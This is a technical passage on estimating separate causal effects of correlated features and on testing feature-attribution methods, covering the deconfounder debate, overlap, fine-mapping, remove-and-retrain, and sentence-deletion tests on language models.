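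Randomising a feature removes this problem for its total effect but not for its direct effect. *Null importance* discusses experiments in which biologists switch off one gene and measure the response of the others. To isolate the direct effect on a particular gene, it compares cells in which all the other genes have the same activity, and claims that this removes the possibility of back-door confounding. That claim is too strong, because some unmeasured stress in the cell may affect both an intermediate gene and the gene of interest. The intermediate gene is then a collider, since the first gene affects it too. Among cells where the intermediate gene has the same activity, those with the first gene switched off will tend to have a different level of stress from the rest, so the gene of interest will differ even if the first gene has no direct effect on it.

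For some data, it isn't clear what the graph should contain. Body mass index means the same thing for every patient, but the pixel in the top left corner may show sky in one photograph and a wall in the next. For this reason, Martin and Haufe restrict their method to features with a fixed meaning. Images would first need a separate model to find meaningful variables, such as the lighting or the position of an object, and errors in that model would carry over to the graph.

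A causal graph may not be enough to advise people on how to change an outcome. Haufe and colleagues cite a result by Karimi and others that reliable recommendations generally require the complete causal model, including the formula for how each feature responds to its causes. Observational data can't determine this model without further assumptions, although weaker methods exist for when it is only partly known.

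An analyst who is unsure of the graph can calculate the scores under each plausible one. For f = x₂ at (1, 1.5), the causal Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ are 0.5 and 1.0 under one explanation of the correlation, and 0 and 1.5 under the other two. The value of x₂ is positive under all three, but whether x₁ receives any credit depends on whether X₁ causes X₂. These data can't confirm that, but an experiment that changes X₁ and measures X₂ could.

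## Estimating separate effects in high-dimensional data

Correlation between features makes it hard to estimate each real feature's effect on the real outcome, even when an analyst has the right causal graph and has measured every common cause. If two features nearly always move together, few cases show what happens when one moves and the other doesn't.

### Two causes that move together

Take an outcome with two causes, neither of which affects the other:

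y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise

Both causes have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is ρ, and the noise is independent of them with variance σ². An ordinary regression on n cases estimates both effects without bias. To find out how precise the estimates are, rewrite the formula with the sum s = x₁ + x₂ and the difference d = x₁ − x₂:

y = ½(β₁ + β₂)s + ½(β₁ − β₂)d + noise

The sum and the difference are uncorrelated, with variances 2(1 + ρ) and 2(1 − ρ). For uncorrelated variables, the variance of an estimated slope is σ²/n divided by the variance of its variable. Doubling each slope gives β₁ + β₂ and β₁ − β₂ and multiplies the variance by four, so with hats for estimates,

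Var(β̂₁ + β̂₂) = [2 / (1 + ρ)] × σ²/n

Var(β̂₁ − β̂₂) = [2 / (1 − ρ)] × σ²/n

Adding the two estimates and halving the result gives β̂₁, whose variance is therefore a quarter of their total:

Var(β̂₁) = [1 / (1 − ρ²)] × σ²/n

In units of σ²/n, the variances are:

| Correlation | One effect | Sum of effects | Difference of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1.05 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 1.0 | 200 |
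| 0.999 | 500 | 1.0 | 2,000 |

With 1,000 cases, σ = 1, two causes correlated at 0.99, and true effects of 0.3 and 0.1, the estimated sum of the effects has a standard error of 0.03, while each separate estimate has a standard error of 0.22. The estimated sum will be close to the true value of 0.4, but the estimate for the second cause will be negative about a third of the time. Estimating the difference between the effects as precisely as their sum would take about 200 times as many cases.

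Statisticians call 1/(1 − ρ²) the variance inflation factor. With more than two features, ρ² is replaced by the share of a feature's variance that all the others together can predict. Pairwise correlations can therefore all be small even when the inflation is huge. If one feature is almost exactly the sum of 100 independent ones, its correlation with each of them is only about 0.1, but together they predict nearly all of its variance.

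### Overlap

The regression still produced an unbiased answer because the analyst knew that the effects were linear. Without a known formula, the analyst needs cases where one cause differs while the others are the same. This condition is called overlap, or positivity.

For a treatment that people either get or don't, let e(X) be the probability of treatment for someone with covariates X, the other measured variables. Overlap requires e(X) to be strictly between 0 and 1. Strict overlap requires it to stay between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. The distance from 0 and 1 matters because, if outcomes have variance σ² with and without treatment, people with covariates X contribute

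σ²/e(X) + σ²/(1 − e(X))

to the lowest variance that general-purpose estimators can achieve. When a coin toss decides the treatment, this is 4σ². For the severely ill patients in the earlier hospital example, 90% of whom got intensive treatment, it is 11σ². At 99.9% it would be about 1,000σ².

Analysts often add covariates to avoid missing a common cause, but *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that this can make strict overlap harder to satisfy. Under strict overlap, no classifier can predict treatment from the covariates with accuracy above 1 − η, but small differences between the groups can add up across many covariates and push accuracy past that limit. Suppose each covariate is normally distributed, independent of the others within each group, and 0.2 standard deviations higher on average among the treated. The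 best classifier is then right 54% of the time with one covariate, 84% with 100 and 99.9% with 1,000.

D'Amour and colleagues turn this into a limit on how much the groups can differ. For two groups of equal size and p covariates, the average gap between the groups' means is at most

√(L/p) × √(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4)

where L is the largest variance that the covariates have in any single direction, computed within each group (the smaller of the two values counts). Take η = 0.1 and covariates with variance 1. If they are independent, L is 1, and the average gap can be at most 0.27 standard deviations with 100 covariates and 0.027 with 10,000. Strict overlap in a study with thousands of unrelated covariates therefore requires groups that are almost perfectly balanced already.

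The limit doesn't tighten for data that vary mostly in a few directions. If every pair of covariates has a correlation of 0.5, L grows in proportion to p, and the limit stays at about 1.9 standard deviations however many covariates the analyst adds. The tightening therefore doesn't apply to data near a low-dimensional manifold, but such data may still lack overlap, and a feature that is an exact function of the others has none.

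Many analysts respond to poor overlap by trimming, or dropping people whose probability of treatment is too close to 0 or 1. The estimate then applies only to the people who remain, unless the effect is the same for everyone. In the example with 1,000 covariates, fewer than 1% of people have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, so trimming to that range would discard nearly everyone. Analysts can sometimes do better by leaving out covariates that predict the treatment but have no other connection with the outcome, since these reduce overlap without removing any confounding.

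Ghosh and Cruz Cortés (2018), in *A Gaussian process framework for overlap and causal effect estimation*, use a classical theorem about Gaussian processes, a common model for random curves. The theorem applies when each person's covariates form a whole curve, such as a continuous recording, and the curves are modeled as Gaussian processes. Under this model, either the treated and untreated curves have the same possible shapes, or a single curve is enough to tell with certainty which group a person belongs to.

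### Inferring a hidden cause from many causes

So far we have assumed that the analyst has measured every common cause. In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, Wang and Blei (2018) proposed the deconfounder, a method that uses correlations among many causes to try to make up for an unmeasured common cause. In their example, a film producer wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre affects both the cast and the revenue, but the producer has no record of it. Because action films share a pool of actors, the cast lists still give some information about genre.

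The method has three steps:

1. Fit a factor model to the casts. Such a model gives each film a few hidden numbers Z and treats the actors' appearances as independent of one another once Z is known.
2. Test the model by hiding some of the casting decisions and checking how well it predicts them. If it passes, estimate Z for each film.
3. Estimate the actors' effects on revenue, adjusting for Z as if it were a measured common cause.

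Wang and Blei argue that a hidden variable affecting several actors' casting would make their appearances depend on one another, so if Z removes all the dependence, no such variable remains. A variable that affects only one actor's casting would not create this dependence, so they assume that the producer has measured every confounder of that kind. They also assume overlap. The method is appealing because the producer can test a factor model, whereas nobody can test the usual assumption that there are no hidden confounders.

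D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, gave counterexamples. A simplified version of his linear one has ten causes, each equal to a hidden variable U plus its own noise, all with variance 1. The outcome is

y = β(x₁ + … + x₁₀) + γU + noise

A regression of y on the ten causes gives each a slope of β + γ/11, where β is the causal effect and γ/11 comes from confounding. Suppose the slope is 0.2 and the leftover variance of y is 1. The data are compatible with any γ from −3.3 to 3.3, so β could be anything from −0.10 to 0.50. The factor model fits the causes perfectly, but the best estimate of U is (x₁ + … + x₁₀)/11. If we include this estimate in the regression, we add a column that the other ten already determine, as income determined tax.

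His other counterexample covers yes-or-no variables, for which the factor model has only one solution. Suppose 30% of films are action films, a certain cast appears only in other genres, and 60% of its films are hits. To find the chance of a hit if the producer gave this cast to a randomly chosen film, you have to average over both genres:

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × (chance of a hit for this cast in an action film)

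No film shows the last number, so the answer could be anything from 42% to 72%. If the cast appears in both genres but nobody recorded each film's genre, we can't tell from its 60% success rate how the hits divide between the genres. D'Amour proves that this dilemma is general. If there is confounding, the data can't determine the joint effects of the causes without assumptions about the form of the outcome model.

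These assumptions can also determine the estimate without the analyst noticing. D'Amour fitted a model of a yes-or-no outcome to 15,000 simulated cases, with a very weak penalty on one quantity that the data do not determine. He could move the estimated effect to almost any point in the range compatible with the data by changing the value that the penalty favoured.

### The reply, and what both sides accept

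Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, objected to the premise that a variable that makes the causes independent of one another must also make them independent of how the outcome would respond. Their *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020) describes a small case in which two causes are independent coin tosses, each 0 or 1. Setting both causes to 1 would give a person an outcome of 1 if their own two tosses differed and 0 if they matched. The causes are already independent, so a factor model makes no correction. Yet everyone whose own tosses are (1, 1) has an outcome of 0, while setting the whole population to (1, 1) would give half of them an outcome of 1.

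They also pointed out that causes may affect one another, as when a doctor prescribes one medicine to treat the side effects of another. A factor that removes this dependence may include a step on the path from the first medicine to the outcome, and adjusting for that factor would hide part of the first medicine's effect. Imai and Jiang (2019) note in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* that causal relations among treatments can also make the factor model fail its test.

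In a reply with the same main title, *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, Wang and Blei (2019) denied that the theory had foundational errors. They advised against using the method when causes affect one another, and stressed that the causes must determine the hidden variable Z exactly, so that Z = f(x₁, …, xₘ) for some function f. This is nearly true when there are many causes and Z is simple. In *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, Wang and Blei (2020) restated their assumptions, using a refinement suggested by Imai and Jiang. The new version requires a hidden variable that removes the confounding for all the causes jointly, and the coin-toss example does not meet this condition.

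In an update to their note, Ogburn and colleagues agreed that the new assumptions are enough for Z to capture the confounding, but showed that they also make it impossible to adjust for Z. The adjustment requires the average outcome for causes a at every value of Z. If the causes determine Z, then causes a only occur with Z = f(a). The average at any other Z is undefined, like the average of y among cases where x = 1 and x² = 10. In the film example, if the cast determines the genre, then no cast appears in two genres, so no data show how a cast would do in another genre.

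Wang and Blei accept that a pinpointed Z violates overlap for the full set of causes, and say that their theorems on effects therefore need further technical assumptions. So the critics seem right about the original promise of an unbiased estimate of every joint effect, given a well-fitting factor model, overlap and no single-cause confounders. D'Amour (2019), in *Comment*, says that the same causes can't serve both as measurements of the confounder and as the treatments whose effects the analyst wants.

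However, the producer can estimate one actor's effect if the rest of the cast reveals the film's genre and that actor works in every genre. The producer can also compare two casts that both appear only in action films, because genre is the same for both. Similarly, geneticists use hundreds of thousands of genetic variants to infer people's ancestry and then test the effect of one variant. Ogburn and colleagues warn that the overlap condition becomes harder to satisfy as the number of effects to estimate approaches the total number of causes.

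Additional measurements can also help. A proxy is a variable that the confounder affects but that has no causal link to the causes or the outcome. When D'Amour added two proxies to his simulation, the weak penalty hardly changed the estimates. *Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses repeated decisions instead. It assumes that each hidden confounder belongs either to one sequence of decisions or to one point in time, so many observations share each confounder and the causes don't have to determine it.

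### Groups, shifts and hidden variables

An analyst who can't separate the effects of correlated causes can often still estimate their combined effect. For the two causes with a correlation of 0.99, the data give a precise estimate of the effect of raising both by one unit. Similarly, if patients always take paracetamol and ibuprofen together, Wang and Blei recommend merging the two drugs into one cause and estimating only the effect of taking both rather than neither.

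A group effect is the effect of one particular joint change in the causes. With true effects of 0.3 and 0.1, raising both causes by 1 raises the outcome by 0.4. Raising only the first cause by 2 would raise the outcome by 0.6, although the sum of the causes rises by 2 in both cases. The data are enough to estimate the effect of raising both causes together well, because that change is in a tangent direction of the manifold.

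Analysts can also ask about shifts that stay within the support. Edward Kennedy has proposed asking what would happen if everyone's odds of treatment were multiplied by some factor. If the odds double, a severely ill patient's chance of intensive treatment goes from 90% to 95% and another patient's from 10% to 18%. A patient who was certain to get the treatment still gets it, so the answer doesn't depend on what would have happened to that patient without it. The usual comparison, between treating everyone and treating no one, requires data on both for every kind of patient. In the hospital example, treatment lowers the risk of death by 5 percentage points and half the patients are severely ill, so doubling the odds would lower the average risk by about 0.3 points. That number may be more useful to a hospital considering a modest change in policy than the effect of treating everyone. It is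 a causal effect only if severity is the only common cause of treatment and death.

It may also help to ask about the hidden variable that makes the features move together. In the example with ten causes, raising U by 1 raises each cause by 1 and the outcome by 10β + γ in total. Assume that U itself shares no common cause with the outcome. The uncertainty about β and γ then mostly cancels:

| Change | Effect on y compatible with the data |
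|---|---|
| Raise one cause by 1 | −0.1 to 0.5 |
| Raise all ten causes by 1 without changing U | −1.0 to 5.0 |
| Raise U by 1 and let the causes follow | 1.7 to 2.3 |

The data resemble the last of these changes, because the causes usually rise together when U does. But this estimate is only useful to someone who can change U, such as a producer choosing a film's genre. It isn't useful to a forecaster, who can't change the air pressure.

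### Sets of genetic variants

Geneticists often face near-perfect correlations because people inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. A genetic study may find dozens of variants associated with a disease in one region when only one of them affects it. Fine-mapping methods are designed to identify that variant, and when the data can't single it out, many of them report a credible set. A 95% credible set is a small group of variants that contains the causal one with a probability of at least 95%, if the method's assumptions hold. SuSiE, a widely used method that Gao Wang and colleagues published in 2020, reports a separate set for each distinct signal in the region.

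Here is an invented case with four variants, exactly one of them causal. Each has a z-score, which is its estimated association with the disease divided by the standard error. If A is causal, the expected z-score of another variant is A's z-score times its correlation with A. If all four variants are equally likely to be causal before the study, and the analyst assumes little about the size of the effect, the probability that a variant is the causal one is roughly proportional to exp(z²/2):

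| Variant | Correlation with A | z-score | Probability of being causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6.00 | 58% |
| B | 0.99 | 5.94 | 40% |
| C | 0.9 | 5.40 | 2% |
| D | 0.5 | 3.00 | less than 0.001% |

The credible set is {A, B}. With four times as many people, the z-scores would double and the probabilities of A and B would become 81% and 19%, so the set would still contain both. Raising A's probability to 97% would take about ten times the original number of people. If A and B always occurred together, no sample would be large enough to separate their effects.

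In this case A has either the whole effect or none of it, and the 58% is the probability that it has the whole effect, not its share of the credit. An attribution that split the credit between A and B would imply that both have an effect, which the analyst has already ruled out. A credible set also gives a laboratory a short list of variants to test.

The set depends on assumptions. If the study didn't measure the causal variant, the set may contain only its neighbours. If ancestry affects both the variants and the disease and the analyst hasn't adjusted for it, the variants may all be non-causal. Studying another population can help, because neighbouring variants are often correlated differently there. If the correlation between A and B were only 0.5 in that population, the same z-score of 6 for A would come with an expected 3 for B, so the data could distinguish the two.

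### Changes that could mean several things

Some separate effects are hard to estimate because they have no single value. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines give the example of total cholesterol in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004). The total includes LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which they take to lower it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 extra units of LDL raise the risk by 1 percentage point and 10 extra units of HDL lower it by 1 point. Raising total cholesterol by 20 units could then have any effect from a 2-point increase in risk to a 2-point decrease, depending on how much of the added cholesterol is LDL and how much is HDL.

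The standard framework for causal inference excludes such cases by assumption. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (Yao, Chu and colleagues, 2020) states the assumption as a requirement that no treatment has versions that lead to different outcomes. Hardly any real treatment meets this literally, since people take even a pill at different times of day. The assumption is harmless when the versions have nearly the same effect, but with total cholesterol the versions have opposite effects.

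If a model's inputs include LDL, HDL and their sum, no real-world experiment can change the sum while holding both parts fixed. By contrast, a change in the tax rate could change the tax owed on a given income.

The effect of a pixel also depends on how the pixel is changed. Someone could darken one pixel of a photograph by editing the file, putting a speck of dirt on the lens, dimming the lights or moving the object. Editing the file is a definite change, so the pixel's effect on the prediction is well defined. The other methods change different sets of pixels and different things in the scene. A pixel's effect on whether the patient in an X-ray has pneumonia is not well defined, because darkening the pixel could mean any such physical change.

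### Learning variables that someone could change

Causal representation learning aims to replace pixels with a small number of variables learned from raw data, such as an object's position and the lighting, and to learn the causal relations among them. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues set out the programme in *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (2021). The effects of these variables would be easier to define, because moving an object is a more definite change than darkening a pixel. They may also be easier to estimate. Thousands of correlated pixels may come from a handful of variables that vary separately, so the data may have enough overlap to estimate each variable's effect.

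The main argument against it is that ordinary data don't single out the right variables. Let u₁ and u₂ be independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that only u₁ affects the outcome. Now define

v₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2

v₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2

These are also independent, with the same distribution, and they generate exactly the same images through a suitably changed formula. Written in terms of v₁ and v₂, the outcome depends on both. A search for independent factors gives no basis for choosing between the two pairs. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind for methods that learn from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

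Researchers can get around this with assumptions about the form of the variables, or with data from before and after known changes. If someone moves only the object between two photographs, the variable that changed is its position. Such before-and-after data seem the most convincing option, but they require the kind of intervention the analyst may have hoped to avoid. Learned variables can also be correlated or share hidden causes with the outcome, and people may be unable to set a variable even if an image determines its value.

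### Breaking the correlation

Randomising both causes separately removes the correlation between them. In the linear example, where the correlation was 0.99, this reduces the variance of the estimated difference between the effects from 200σ²/n to 2σ²/n. An experiment with 1,000 cases therefore separates the effects as precisely as 100,000 observed cases. If a coin toss sets each cause to high or low, each of the four combinations occurs in about a quarter of the cases, so overlap holds by design, and hidden variables no longer influence which combination a case gets. The experimenter must set both causes, because randomising x₁ alone gives only its total effect.

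Experimenters can get better estimates of separate effects with only partial control over the causes. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ keep their correlation of 0.99, but someone adds a small random nudge to each case's x₁, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and x₂ doesn't respond. The variance in x₁ that can't be predicted from x₂ then rises from 0.02 to 0.06, and the variance of the estimated effect of x₁ falls from 50σ²/n to 17σ²/n. An analyst who suspects a hidden common cause can estimate the effect from the nudges alone, adjusting for the values that x₁ and x₂ had beforehand. This estimate has a variance of 25σ²/n, half of what it was without the nudges, and the hidden cause can't bias it because that cause didn't influence the nudges.

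## Checking attributions against the effects of real changes

If an attribution score describes a cause, it implies what will happen when that cause changes, so the direct test is to change it. To test an input's effect on the prediction, you edit its value and rerun the model. To test a real feature's effect on the prediction, you have to change the feature in the world, record the new inputs and run the model on them. To test the feature's effect on the outcome, you also have to measure the outcome. Most published tests of attributions use easier methods, and some measure none of these effects.

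### Deleting the highest-scoring features

A deletion test replaces the highest-scoring features with a blank value, such as the average colour of a photograph, and tracks how fast the output or the accuracy falls. A photograph with patches blanked out is an impossible input of the kind discussed earlier, so the network may fail because the image is strange. A steep fall therefore doesn't establish that the scores found the features that matter, though people usually interpret it that way.

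In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. It classified 76.68% of intact test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after a random 90% of the pixels were blanked out. New networks trained on photographs blanked out in the same way reached 63.53%. So only about 13 of the 76 lost points reflect missing information, and the other 63 arose because the first network had never seen such images.

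A deletion test measures how one network responds to one kind of edit. This answers the first causal question, but only for an edit few people care about, and the answer can change with the choice of blank value.

### Retraining after the deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, to separate lost information from strangeness:

1. Compute the attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
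2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered set, and measure their accuracy on altered test images.
4. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after removing random pixels.

On three collections of photographs, removing the pixels chosen by gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) hurt accuracy no more than removing random pixels, and often less. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image didn't help, but averaging the squared gradients helped a lot.

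However, the retrained networks differ from the one that produced the scores, and they can use substitutes for the removed features. Suppose a model uses only x₁, which equals the outcome, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁. After x₁ is removed, a retrained model can use x₂ and still explain 98% of the variance in the outcome. A ranking that correctly put x₁ first would therefore look poor. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of a feature is removed. They remove pixels in stages partly for this reason, but almost every pixel in a photograph has neighbours that can substitute for it.

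This may also explain why the test seems to favour smooth maps. Removing pixels according to a smooth map takes out a pixel together with its neighbours, so less is left to substitute for it. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the test on small photographs from CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients and two other methods, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. The method proposed in that paper did better, and smoothing its maps brought it level with the best. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version presented at a 2026 workshop, describes a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR and in a later variant designed to improve on it.

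The replacement value causes problems even after retraining. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) cites several studies of the pitfalls of using one fixed value. For example, if blanking out the pixels an attribution selects leaves a bird-shaped hole, a new network can learn to recognise birds by that shape.

Hooker and colleagues also checked their test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They deliberately ranked the 12 uninformative features first. Deleting these features quickly ruined the model's accuracy without retraining, but with retraining, accuracy held until they began deleting the four informative ones. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gives a useless ranking a good score.

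Their formula for the data suggests another reading. All 16 features share a common noise term, so the 12 uninformative ones generally act as suppressors. The original model did depend on them, and the deletion test detected this. The retrained models could do without them because combining the four informative features was enough to cancel most of the noise. Remove-and-retrain therefore measures how much information the remaining features contain about the outcome, and can't be used to answer any of the three causal questions.

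### What a score tells you about a change

Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and gives a 40% chance of approval at the baseline income of 50,000 and 60% at an applicant's income of 60,000. Any method that satisfies completeness must give income a score of 20 percentage points. The chance of approval might rise steadily from 50,000 to 60,000 and beyond, peak at 70% at 55,000 and then decline, or reach 60% at 55,000 and stay flat. A small pay rise would help the applicant in the first case, hurt in the second and do nothing in the third, but the score is the same in all three.

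Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this into a theorem about methods that are complete and "linear". Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values have both properties. The theorem needs two more assumptions:

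- The baseline includes some values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include functions with any behaviour of interest inside that range and simple bends outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Now take two possible behaviours, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income", and any rule for choosing between them from the scores. Let p be the rule's worst-case probability of being right among models of the first kind, and q the same for the second kind. The theorem states that

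p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. The proof works like the bank example. Changing the function far from the applicant can move the score to any value without affecting the model's behaviour nearby, so models of both kinds can have identical scores.

The theorem is about what users can infer from methods that meet two reasonable requirements, although Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no method can meet a small set of such requirements at once. It holds even without correlated features or impossible inputs. Keeping every input realistic would not have helped the bank's applicant, because all the incomes in the example were already ordinary.

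The guarantee is for the worst case, so a rule could fail it and still work for nearly every network people train. Scores are also informative when the user knows more about the model. If the model is linear, dividing a feature's score by the feature's distance from the baseline gives its exact weight. For a small enough change, the gradient is sufficient because it measures the local response directly.

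Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at averages over models. They take f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and state that the score has the opposite sign to the slope for more than a quarter of these models. Their only condition is that the average of xⁿ over the baseline lies between ½ and 1, which isn't quite enough. With n = 2 and a baseline that averages zero, the slope is positive when a exceeds 0.5, but the score is positive only when a exceeds some number above 2, so at least 29% of the models get the wrong sign. With n = 2 and a baseline fixed at 0.8, which also meets the condition, only about 2% do.

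They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range, holding the others fixed, and recorded the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether an increase would raise the output and at identifying the features the output was most sensitive to. Gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

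The result about direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bilodeau and colleagues took a high score to mean that increasing the feature would raise the output. In the rain model, the low barometer reading had a score of +20, yet raising the reading lowers the forecast. If a linear model's features are above average as often as below, this rule is right only half the time, even though the weights can be calculated exactly from the scores. The result about sensitivity doesn't have this problem because it uses only the size of the score.

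Their practical advice is to run the model on the changed input instead of relying on a score. This is sound in any case and takes only two evaluations.

### Images with known answers

Researchers can also test scores on artificial data for which they know the right answer. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, generated 8 × 8 pixel images in two classes. The class changed the brightness of two patches, one at the upper left and one at the lower left. A random disturbance, unrelated to the class, affected the upper left and upper right corners together, which made the upper right corner a suppressor. Every pixel also had some correlated noise.

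The experiment used 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. Linear classifiers trained on these datasets were almost always right at the strongest signal. An attribution method's grade was the chance that a randomly chosen pixel from the two class-related patches had a larger absolute score than a randomly chosen pixel from elsewhere. A grade of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

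| Method | Result at the strongest signal |
|---|---|
| Pattern, two extensions of it to neural networks, and FIRM | close to 1 |
| Correlation of each pixel with the model's output | next best, but more variable |
| SHAP, and two methods that pass credit back through a network's layers | moderate |
| LIME and two versions of permutation importance | about 0.6 |
| Anchors, which looks for a few features that fix the prediction | poor |

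FIRM, like Pattern, measures how the output varies with one feature when the others vary as they normally do. Both permutation methods rated the upper right corner, which contained no signal, as more important than the lower left patch, which was pure signal. The SHAP result is for a version that takes correlations into account, so it doesn't show how the more common marginal scores would perform.

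The grading measures whether a method finds pixels associated with the class, which is useful for someone choosing which brain regions to study further. But scoring best doesn't make a method's attributions causal. In these images the class determines the pixels, so changing a pixel has no effect on the true class, and the correct answer to the third causal question is zero for every pixel.

### Mutating DNA in the laboratory

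Gene regulation offers a stronger test, because biologists can make the same change in a cell that a programmer makes in a model's input. In saturation mutagenesis, they produce every one-letter mutation of a stretch of regulatory DNA, attach each version to a reporter gene, put it into cells and measure how much RNA it produces. *Saturation mutagenesis of twenty disease-associated regulatory elements at single base-pair resolution* (Kircher et al., 2019) reports measurements of more than 30,000 mutations made this way.

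Such an experiment can separately change DNA letters that people nearly always inherit together, which removes the correlations between them. The main limitation is that the reporter gene usually sits outside its natural surroundings, so a mutation may have a different effect in the genome or in another type of cell.

If an attribution disagrees with a laboratory measurement, either the attribution misdescribes the model or the model's prediction is wrong. Rerunning the model on the mutated sequence shows which. Suppose the gradient implies that a mutation will lower activity by 0.4, but the rerun model and the laboratory measurement both give a fall of 0.1. The error is then in the gradient's estimate of the model's response. If the gradient and the rerun model both give a fall of 0.4 but the laboratory measurement shows a rise, the error is in the model's prediction. Correcting the gradient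 for the geometry of DNA inputs, as described earlier, can help only with the first kind of error.

Models have done well on this test. *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions* (Avsec et al., 2021) introduced Enformer, a network that predicts gene activity from long stretches of DNA. Enformer predicted the effects measured by saturation mutagenesis more accurately than earlier models.

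Two studies from 2023, *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (Huang and colleagues) and *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA sequence highlights shortcomings* (Sasse and colleagues), found a serious weakness in such models. They gave the models the DNA of many individuals and compared the predicted activity of each gene with measurements from the same people. Enformer and similar models were good at predicting which genes are more active than others. But for many genes they got the direction of the differences between people wrong, predicting higher activity for people who had lower activity.

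The training data are probably part of the reason. These models learned from a single reference genome, so their training data included many different genes but never the same gene with one letter changed. A model can therefore predict well for new genes but still have to extrapolate to predict the effect of a single mutation. If one common variant accounts for most of the predicted variation in a gene, getting the sign of its effect wrong reverses the ordering of the whole population.

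In *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data* (2024), Rastogi and colleagues found that training on the DNA of many people improved predictions for new people, but only for genes that were in the training data.

AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, takes up to a million DNA letters as input. In its developers' comparisons, it matched or beat the best existing models on nearly all of 26 tests of predicted variant effects. Google DeepMind said at the release that it had not designed or validated the model for predictions about personal genomes, which it called a known challenge. So by 2026 predicted mutation effects are more useful for choosing which experiments to run than they were in 2023, but they don't replace those experiments.

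### Removing sentences and words from a prompt

With a language model, researchers can test attributions directly by deleting a sentence from the prompt and measuring how the prediction changes. Users can make the same deletion, so the test measures the effect of a real edit. The remaining text may still be odd. The test can also miss a sentence's role when another sentence repeats the same fact, because deleting only one of them doesn't change the prediction.

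Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, used such deletions to find out whether an explanation of one model holds for another. They gave eleven models, from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. They removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds of "yes". For each pair of models, they computed r², the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's accounts for. The medians were:

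| Quantity compared | Median r² between models |
|---|---|
| Answer (log-odds of "yes") | 0.72 |
| Effect of removing a sentence | 0.45 |
| Effect of removing a word | 0.17 |

Measurement noise doesn't explain the disagreement about sentences, because repeated measurements agreed with an r² of at least 0.91. Shuffled effects gave 0.175.

Part of the gap between agreement on answers and agreement on the effects of removing sentences comes from pooling questions whose answer is "yes" with those whose answer is "no". Two competent models will both give high log-odds for the first group and low log-odds for the second, which is enough to produce a high r² for answers. The gap therefore doesn't establish that the models reach the same answers for different reasons. Among questions whose answer is "yes", r² was 0.50 for answers and 0.43 for effects. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only questions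 that both models got right, agreement was higher on effects than on answers.

They also tested attention, the weights a language model uses to combine information from different parts of a text. People often read these weights as importance scores. Average attention was very similar across the open models, with a median r² of 0.90, but it accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in the effects of removing sentences. So agreement between models is not evidence that a score measures an effect.

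An open model can be a useful stand-in for a closed one in favourable cases. When one sentence strongly supported the answer, Qwen 2.5-14B identified the passage sentence with the most influence on GPT-4o 82% of the time. Picking a sentence by word overlap succeeded 63% of the time. On the remaining two thirds of the questions, Qwen succeeded 47% of the time. The study left out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't give users the necessary probabilities, so it provides little evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

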